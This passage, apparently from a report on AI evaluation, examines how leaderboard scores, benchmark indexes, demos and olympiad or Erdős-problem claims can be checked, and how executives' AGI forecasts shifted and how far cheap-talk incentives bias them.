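Outside testers choose their own tasks and apply the same rules to every company. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets the public do the judging. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, as Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, on the scale that chess players know as Elo:

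P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings, and Arena picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. In 2025 Google promoted an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro by citing a 24-point rise on this leaderboard, to 1470. The formula gives 0.534 for a 24-point difference, so voters would prefer the new version in about 53 of 100 comparisons, and a 100-point lead would raise that only to 64.

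Votes measure what people like, which may differ from what is correct, especially when a question is too hard for voters to check the answers. Companies can also tune a model to please voters.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at Cohere's research lab, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, found that Arena let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The paper examined about two million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google and Amazon were also among the main beneficiaries. Publishing only the best result violates an assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to calculate scores, that the votes are an unbiased sample. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

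"The Leaderboard Illusion" also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena voting data, which they could use to train their models for the leaderboard. In the paper's experiments, training a model on such data improved its results on a related test by up to 112 percent.

Arena disputed most of this. It wrote that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company, including Cohere, which had tested nine. The 112 percent gain came from a fixed set of 500 questions, with an AI judge grading the answers instead of human voters. Arena also called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

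The argument about the size of the gain depends on why the versions' scores differ. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. Two identical copies of one model, entered for the paper, scored 1069 and 1054, and Arena gave the first score a margin of error of 27 points. If that is a 95 percent margin, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 14, and picking the best of ten identical copies would gain about 21 points. Most of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences in quality.

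Testing several versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best score is harmless if the company releases the version that won. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place, but the version people could download ranked far lower. Arena seems right that the simulation in "The Leaderboard Illusion" exaggerates the effect of luck, but the paper was right about disclosure, since readers couldn't see how many versions a company had discarded. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes.

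### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests, most of which Artificial Analysis runs itself. According to the company, version 5.0 weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at 25% each. Some tests are graded against a definite answer or by a program. For long business tasks, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work. Using judges from three companies limits the advantage a model might get from being graded by a model from its own developer.

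Even when an independent group runs the tests, its choice of tests can change which model leads. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Later that month, Artificial Analysis swapped in harder tests and the two models tied at 53. On version 5.0, released in the autumn, Astra led by 57 to 50. Artificial Analysis had planned these changes to make the index harder to game and closer to real work, and nothing suggests that it meant to help OpenAI.

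Testers also have to decide what counts as the model. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some questions about cybersecurity and biology, and can pass them to one of the company's Opus models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some testers scored Fable alone, counting refusals as failures, while others let Opus answer. Artificial Analysis let Opus answer, which happened on about 8 percent of tasks. This is closer to what a customer gets, but the score partly reflects Opus's performance.

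Shao reported that Google's best released model was tenth on the index at the start of September. By late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It found that Gemini 4 Neon was slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17 percent less per task.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models eventually score close to 100 percent on any fixed test, after which the test can't tell them apart. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks on one scale. It compares tests through the models that have taken more than one of them, so a high score on a hard test counts for more. The expected score of a model on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

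score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. A model with C equal to D scores 50 percent. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent, one 30 points above scores 95 percent, and one 40 points above scores 98 percent. A ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the curve but only 3 near the top, where it is hard to detect.

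Small gaps on this index mean little. Epoch AI's scores for Claude Opus 4.7 (156.3, with a range of about 153 to 164) and GPT-5 (150, with a range of 147 to 156) have overlapping ranges. On November 11, 2026, Epoch's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Gemini 4 Argon came out between the two records but didn't set one. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the index, and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch owns and runs the index.

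In September the three measures ranked Astra and Fable 5.1 differently, according to Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Arena's agent leaderboard put Fable first, though the margins of error overlapped, Artificial Analysis had the two tied, and Epoch put Astra ahead. The measures assess different things, so a company can often find one that ranks its model first.

### The edited Gemini video

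Demonstrations are harder to check than scores because viewers see only what the company filmed. On December 6, 2023, along with the MMLU result, Google released a six-minute video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person draw a duck, hide a ball under a cup and make hand gestures, and to talk with them in real time. Google said in the video's YouTube description that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers.

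Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that it had made its Gemini demonstration video by giving the model still images from the footage and typing the prompts. In the video, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from three silent gestures. A post for developers, which Google published at the time of the launch, showed that the team had given the model pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing, and added the hint that it was a game.

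Oriol Vinyals, then one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and answers were real but shortened, and that the video showed what people could build with Gemini. That defends the model's ability to interpret pictures, but not the speed, the spoken conversation or the missing hint, which made the video impressive. Customers couldn't test any of it because Google didn't release Gemini Ultra until February 2024. By 2025 the Gemini app could hold a spoken conversation about what a phone's camera showed, so the video was misleading mainly about what Gemini could do in 2023.

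### Two gold medals at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems, each worth seven points, over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days.

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's Olympiad problems under the students' time limits, without tools or the internet. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI published them. Three former Olympiad medallists recruited by OpenAI graded the proofs and agreed on a score of 35 out of 42.

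Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The Olympiad's graders had marked its work. Hassabis wrote that DeepMind had waited because the organisers had asked AI companies not to announce results until experts had verified them and the students had been recognised. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's effort, said that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking scheme. The threshold for gold was 35, so OpenAI would have earned silver with one point less.

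OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company had not been part of the official arrangement. He said he had told one organiser about the announcement in advance, and that OpenAI had waited until after the closing ceremony, as the organiser had asked. But an Olympiad coordinator said the organisers had wanted companies to wait a week after the ceremony, and that many of his colleagues thought the announcement rude.

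The dispute was more about etiquette and grading than mathematics. Anyone with the training could read both companies' proofs, and nobody found a serious mistake in OpenAI's. Google had stronger evidence for its medal claim, but neither company's evidence showed how its model had produced the proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could repeat the results. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a human team's results would also change greatly if its members had more time, worked together and submitted only their best attempts.

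### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, collects on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used thousands of GPT-5 queries to search for solutions to problems the site listed as open. They reported finding solutions to ten. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on eleven more.

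Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved these. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to Weil's post with "this is embarrassing". Weil deleted it and said he had misunderstood. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher whose own post had given the same impression, also apologised. Days earlier, Bubeck had correctly described one such case as a successful literature search. Such searches are useful because they can find forgotten papers that use different terms from the question.

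Hassabis was right about the claim, but a rival's joke about one post was weak evidence of what such models would soon do. DeepMind's own AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems in 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that any network where no single link holds two parts together has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In September, OpenAI published a proof, made with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, down from the best earlier bound of 240. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, followed in November.

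### What outsiders can check

Proofs are the easiest claims to check. A computer can verify a proof in Lean without any information about the model that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the company's claim and search for earlier solutions, the step that went wrong with the Erdős problems.

Outsiders can check a score on a public benchmark once the company has released the model and its settings, but this can be expensive. Artificial Analysis paid $2,407 to run its index on Gemini 4 Argon, according to figures that Willison cites, and some of the runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $40,000. Outsiders' results can also differ from the company's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, OpenAI reported a two-point lead for Astra over Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis measured a seven-point lead.

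Private tests are harder to cheat on because their questions don't circulate, but readers have to trust whoever runs them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this problem and counts Arena among the private evaluators because it hides part of its process. Readers also have to consider the tester's business ties. Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before its launch.

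Outsiders can't check a company's internal benchmarks, or any score for a model that only the company can run. They also usually can't check how a result was produced, including how many failed attempts the company discarded, how much computing it used and how much people helped. These details don't affect whether a proof is correct, but they determine whether a customer with the same model could expect to get one.

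## What executives forecast about AGI

Outsiders have even less to check in laboratory leaders' forecasts of AGI than in test scores and proofs, because the dates lie in the future and the leaders disagree about what AGI is. Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. In 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him and is now its chief AGI scientist, has given nearly the same date since 2011. At OpenAI, President Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and in an interview published the same week, Altman called the term irrelevant.

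The table converts phrases such as "two to three years" into calendar years.

| Speaker | When | Capability | Definition | Date forecast | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2011 | human-level AGI | none given | most likely 2025, mean 2028 | a probability distribution |
| Legg | October 2023 | AGI | does the mental tasks people typically can | by 2028 | 50% |
| Legg | December 2025 | "minimal" AGI | as in 2023 | by 2028 | 50% |
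| Hassabis | June 2025 | AGI | all human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 | 50% |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | AGI | same | by 2031 | very likely |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI | same | 2029–2031 | give or take a year |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | same | 2028–2029 | none given |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "powerful AI" | beats Nobel winners in most relevant fields, works alone for weeks | 2026 at the earliest | could take much longer |
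| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | none beyond that | 2027–2028 | none given |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "powerful AI" | as in 2024 | 2027–2028 at the earliest | could take considerably longer |
| Altman | March 2024 | "quite capable" systems | none given | by the end of the decade | expects it, possibly sooner |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | does what very skilled people in important jobs do | by January 2029 | "probably" |
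| Altman | October 2025 | automated AI researcher | none given | March 2028 | a goal OpenAI might miss |
| Altman | September 2026 | AGI | "very poorly defined" | "sort of" here, or close | none given |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI | left to the reader | now | "I think we're there" |

### Hassabis shortens his forecast

Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 and has often described it as a twenty-year project, so he has long had a date around 2030 in mind. In 2025 TIME reported his forecast that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, and called it rather pessimistic by industry standards. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported that he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI in that period. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he still gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

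He soon became more confident. 澎湃新闻 reports that in April he called AGI very likely within five years, with compute as the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he narrowed this to three to five years and said he would be off by no more than a year. He expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to unfold ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century.

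Demis Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years in an interview with Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal, published in October. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala warns in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures. Some report that he gave longer estimates at Davos and at a summit in India in February, so his forecast may not have shortened as steadily as the Journal suggests when it summarizes his estimate from earlier in 2026 as "three to five years".

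Part of the change is due to time passing. Someone who always expected AGI at the end of 2032 would have said "seven and a half years" in June 2025 and "about six" in October 2026. The middle of Hassabis's range fell from seven and a half years to two and a half, so the implied date also moved, from late 2032 to spring 2029. More than a year of that shift came between June and October 2026, although the October forecast fits within the June one if one allows for the one-year margin. The comparison with 2025 is rough because he gave a 50 percent probability for that year's range and none for the latest one.

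Hassabis has said little in public about why he changed his mind. 澎湃新闻 points to progress at Isomorphic Labs but doesn't quote him making that connection, and the company had not yet tested a drug in people. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the interview, he compared scientific progress to systems that improve slowly at first and then leap. Someone who expects a leap might shorten a forecast after a few good results. Others in the field had many such results to draw on in 2026, but Hassabis doesn't seem to have said which ones persuaded him.

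Hassabis has been clearer about what today's models lack. According to InternetUA, he said they don't think consistently enough or come up with original ideas. He told Kantrowitz in an earlier interview, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can't learn a job over several months as a new employee would, except by keeping notes. Hassabis also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A forecast of two to three years implies that somebody will solve these problems soon, or that they will matter less than he thought.

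### The Einstein test

Hassabis has changed his forecast of when AGI will arrive but has kept his definition of it. He told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that AGI is "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", according to a transcript on Versolexis. He uses the brain as the standard because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a test for AGI. As Kanchwala describes it, engineers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a different version, in which the system's knowledge stops at 1901 and it would have to produce Einstein's main results of 1905, including special relativity and E = mc², without outside hints.

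The choice of year matters a lot. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and realised that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. A system with the 1911 library would have most of the ingredients of general relativity and need to combine them. With the 1901 library, it would have the experiments that troubled physicists, but it would have to work out for itself that time isn't universal.

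Either version would be difficult to run, partly because there may be too little text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes nearly a million old volumes from Harvard's library, which come to 242 billion tokens. That is under 2 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and some of the books are too recent. A model might therefore fail only because it was trained on too little text. Engineers would also have to remove every later preface, footnote and catalogue entry that revealed the answer. The examiners, who know the answer, could easily hint at it in their questions.

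Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed the test, which is a fair objection to using it for ordinary human-level ability. But Hassabis wants a system that can do whatever human minds, including Einstein's, can do. He hopes to work with AGI and human scientists on the next level of physics, so the test measures the ability he most wants to use.

The proofs of 2026 are impressive, but they don't meet this standard. Bernhard Riemann had posed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians had agreed for generations that it was worth proving. Einstein had to find the right question as well as the answer. Hassabis is asking something closer to whether AI could have come up with a hypothesis like Riemann's.

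### What Legg, Amodei and OpenAI mean

Legg sets a lower bar for AGI. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described it as a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. No test could cover every such task, so he proposed starting with a broad set of them. If a system matched people on the whole set, and determined critics still couldn't find a task where it fell short, he would call it AGI for practical purposes.

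His forecast is also the oldest of the group. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mode (its most likely value) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. He assumed no disaster such as a nuclear war. For a log-normal curve, the date with even odds follows from the other two:

median = (mode × mean²)^(1/3)

At the start of 2012, Shane Legg's forecast for AGI had a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which puts the median at about the end of 2026. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, a year or two later than his median twelve years earlier. He traced the forecast to reading Ray Kurzweil's work around 2000, which convinced him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially and make learning programs much more valuable.

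In December 2025 Legg kept the same odds for what he called minimal AGI and put full AGI a few years later. He defined full AGI as covering the whole range of human thought, including feats such as inventing new theories in physics, which is close to Hassabis's definition of AGI. Hassabis is therefore forecasting a harder achievement than Legg for about the same date, 2028 or so. Legg made his forecast before the advances of 2026 and may also have changed his mind since.

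Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It could also control robots and laboratory equipment, though it would not need a body. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

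Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Three months later at Davos, as Kanchwala notes, he predicted AI that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that it might be only one to two years away. His earliest date is thus about a year later than it was, while Hassabis's has moved closer. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel there was about a 90 percent chance of it within ten years and roughly an even chance within one to three.

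A system could be powerful AI in Amodei's sense without being AGI in Hassabis's sense. For example, millions of copies of an AI system that is excellent at biology and programming could greatly speed up medical research, even if none of them could learn continually, as Hassabis's definition requires. A single slow machine with the full mental range of an average adult would meet Legg's minimal definition of AGI, but it would not be Amodei's "country of geniuses".

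OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by gentic.news, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system can do rather than how it thinks, so a system could qualify without original ideas if it did enough routine work well. The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most", and the answer could depend on whether one counts hours, wages or occupations, and on whether physical work is included.

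In an Information Age article, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definition. She pointed out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can change this too. If machines make translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of the economy, so doing it well counts for less towards "most" valuable work. Johnson also criticised OpenAI's other definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", for not specifying which humans or which tasks.

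Google DeepMind researchers have tried to avoid the problem by dividing AGI into levels. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues ranked systems by how they compare with skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. For example, a "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult, and an "expert" AGI would match the top tenth. They put the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level, "emerging". Executives have mostly continued to talk about AGI as if it will arrive on a single date.

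### Altman loses interest in the word

In March 2024, Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner. He was more definite in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg that OpenAI or someone else would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In the same interview, he described AGI as a system that can do what very skilled people in important jobs do.

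By the summer of 2025, Sam Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", Fortune (2025) reported. He later suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In October 2025 he set OpenAI the narrower goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that the company might fail. This goal is easier to judge than a forecast about AGI, because people have a fairly good idea of what a researcher does.

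But Altman still used the term AGI in July 2026, when he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that it was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On September 1, 2026, the journalist Alex Heath's podcast released an interview with Altman, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. In remarks quoted by Information Age, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He said that declaring AGI wouldn't matter and that people at OpenAI talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". But he also said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and consider them AGI.

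OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. At a press briefing, Brockman called the model a generational leap (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said that people looking back in a few years might date AGI's arrival to around this time, and perhaps to this model. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman was more cautious than the headlines suggested. He called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and left readers to decide for themselves. His own view was "I think we're there", according to a Washington Post report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He was less specific in an interview before the launch, when he thought OpenAI's previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*.

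Brockman told Fortune (2026) that Astra could count as the start of the AGI era, mainly because it can use a computer. Earlier AI systems usually needed a special connector for each program they worked with, and many programs had none. Astra can look at a screen and operate the software as a person would, so in principle it can do any office task that people do on a computer. Brockman said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had come in bits and pieces.

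Altman made a similar case at a preview for important customers, according to Axios (2026). He expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things that matter, and called this "a very AGI-like thing". Both men thought the boundary of AGI was vague and that OpenAI was at or near it, so they disagreed less than their best-known quotes suggest, but Brockman was willing to announce this view at a product launch.

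Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells OpenAI many of its chips, wrote the following Monday that "AGI has arrived". Siegler (2026), however, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, found Brockman flippant and predicted that every headline would use the phrase. He thought it would feed public hostility to AI and distract from more important news, such as earlier models' role in supervising Astra's training.

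The reactions to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, show that people can agree about a model and still disagree about AGI. Brockman posted that the test was "now saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation, which had measured a near-perfect score for Astra using one of its two harnesses, called the model meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

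Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't persuade him because its games measure how quickly and efficiently someone adapts to a new problem, which is only part of human intelligence. He was confident that someone could find a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Running ARC-AGI-3 again wouldn't resolve his disagreement with Brockman, who was thinking about useful work on a computer and could accept that such tasks exist while still believing in the AGI era.

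The laboratories are similarly divided over memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that how a system remembers is a detail, so long as it can adapt to what its user needs. He said that letting a model write notes to itself had worked far better than anyone at OpenAI would have expected two years earlier. Hassabis counts continual learning among the unsolved problems. In October, seven weeks after Astra's launch, he still thought AGI was at least two years away.

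### Why the word once had contractual force

A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted by Siegler). The trigger had been part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and got rights to use its technology short of AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The aim was to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control rather than license them commercially. But the board could also end Microsoft's access to future models by deciding that one of them was AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, had a reason to resist.

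The companies later tried to make the decision less subjective. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This definition doesn't measure cognitive ability, so a model could pass Hassabis's Einstein test and still not count as AGI if it couldn't generate enough profit.

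In October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement again. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end its access. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

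That link ended in April 2026, when a further revision made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. If OpenAI's board had adopted Brockman's view of Astra in 2024, it could have started a dispute over one of the most valuable contracts in the industry. By September 2026, Brockman could share that view with reporters without changing what either company owed the other.

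## How accurate and informative the forecasts are

Brockman's welcome to the AGI era changed nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it could still help the company with investors, recruits and customers. Most forecasts by laboratory leaders raise the same difficulty, because the speaker knows more than the listener, faces no penalty for naming a date, and gains if people believe it. Such forecasts can still be informative despite this bias, and over the past two years AI company leaders have been closer to the truth about AI progress than most outsiders.

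### Why executives might lean one way or the other

AI companies have an obvious incentive to name an early date. Investors pay more for a company that seems about to build something enormously valuable, and researchers want to work there when it does. OpenAI was talking to private investors about a new funding round when Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar point about Amodei, who gains if people think that AI is advancing quickly and that his earlier forecasts came true.

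Other incentives favour cautious forecasts. Legislators may want stricter rules for AI if its makers expect it to overtake people within two years, and people remember missed dates. Redwood adds that Anthropic's plan for reducing the dangers of AI depends partly on public trust in what the company says about its models, which exaggeration would damage.

It's often hard to tell which incentive is behind a forecast. On September 6, 2026, three days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a post about how much AI was speeding up its research. The same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he wanted mandatory safety rules and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. A company that cared only about its valuation would be unlikely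 to ask for these limits. But a warning that a product is dangerously capable is also a kind of advertisement, and Pachocki thought the need for defences was a strong argument for training smarter models quickly.

Google DeepMind has less need to impress investors because Alphabet funds it, and in 2025 Hassabis predicted later dates for AGI than Altman or Amodei did. This fits the theory that fundraising leads companies to predict earlier dates, but Hassabis also defines AGI more strictly, and three companies are too few to test the theory.

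Executives may also believe everything they say. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join a company trying to build it, so even honest leaders would tend to give earlier dates than the average expert. Even if Amodei is sincere, his forecasts could still be biased in this way.

### What a listener can learn from a biased speaker

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can verify it. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that AGI is very far away and 1 means that it is about to arrive. The speaker knows the number. The listener knows only that every value is equally likely, and has to make a guess after hearing the speaker. The speaker would like that guess to be a little too high, by a bias b. Their losses are

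listener's loss = (guess − truth)²

speaker's loss = (guess − truth − b)²

If b = 0.05 and the listener believed exact numbers, a speaker who knew the truth was 0.60 would say 0.65. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the speaker would say 0.70, and so on. Exact numbers therefore can't be trusted, even though the two people want almost the same thing.

Vague messages can work, because a speaker who exaggerates has to jump all the way to the next message. For each message, the listener guesses the middle of the range it covers. At the boundary between two ranges, the speaker must be indifferent between the two guesses, which makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here. If the lowest range has length x, three ranges fill the whole scale when

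x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1

so x is about 0.13. Four ranges won't fit, since the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2. The speaker therefore has at most three distinguishable messages:

| Message | Truth lies between | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "far off" | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "some way off" | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "soon" | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

Suppose the truth is 0.40 and the speaker would like a guess of 0.45. Saying "some way off" produces a guess of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while saying "soon" produces 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The speaker therefore does better with "some way off", the accurate message. When the truth is just above 0.47, "soon" becomes the better choice.

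The listener's typical error (the root mean square) falls from 0.29 with no message to 0.13 with one. As the speaker's bias, b, grows, the speaker has fewer usable messages, and once b reaches 0.25 the listener learns nothing. The listener also learns nothing if the speaker wants the highest possible guess regardless of the truth, as may be the case for someone trying to sell shares soon.

The ranges are also unequal. "Soon", the message the speaker is most tempted to use, covers more than half the scale, while "far off" covers about an eighth. So a listener can estimate the timing more precisely when an executive says something unwelcome to the company. Under the model, small revisions also call for some caution. When Hassabis changed his forecast from "three to five years" in June 2026 to "two to three" in October, a sceptical listener might reasonably have heard "soon" both times.

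None of these numbers measures a real company. The listener in the model knows exactly how biased the speaker is, but nobody knows how biased Altman, Amodei or Hassabis is. The model's speaker also knows the truth, whereas the executives are partly guessing, and much of the error in their forecasts probably comes from ordinary ignorance.

Lying is also riskier for them in some statements than in others. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but can't lie. Nobody can check a forecast of "AGI by 2029" before 2029, but Anthropic's employees have a fair idea whether Claude wrote most of last month's code, so a false claim about the code is riskier.

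### How forecasters have done so far

A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article by the writer Benjamin Todd, argued that chief executives' incentives make their statements weak evidence, and that people should listen to independent experts and forecasters instead. Todd later compared the different groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He began with his own article from March 2025 and the formal forecasts he made later that year as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel regularly asks the same questions of experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events.

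Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
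| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
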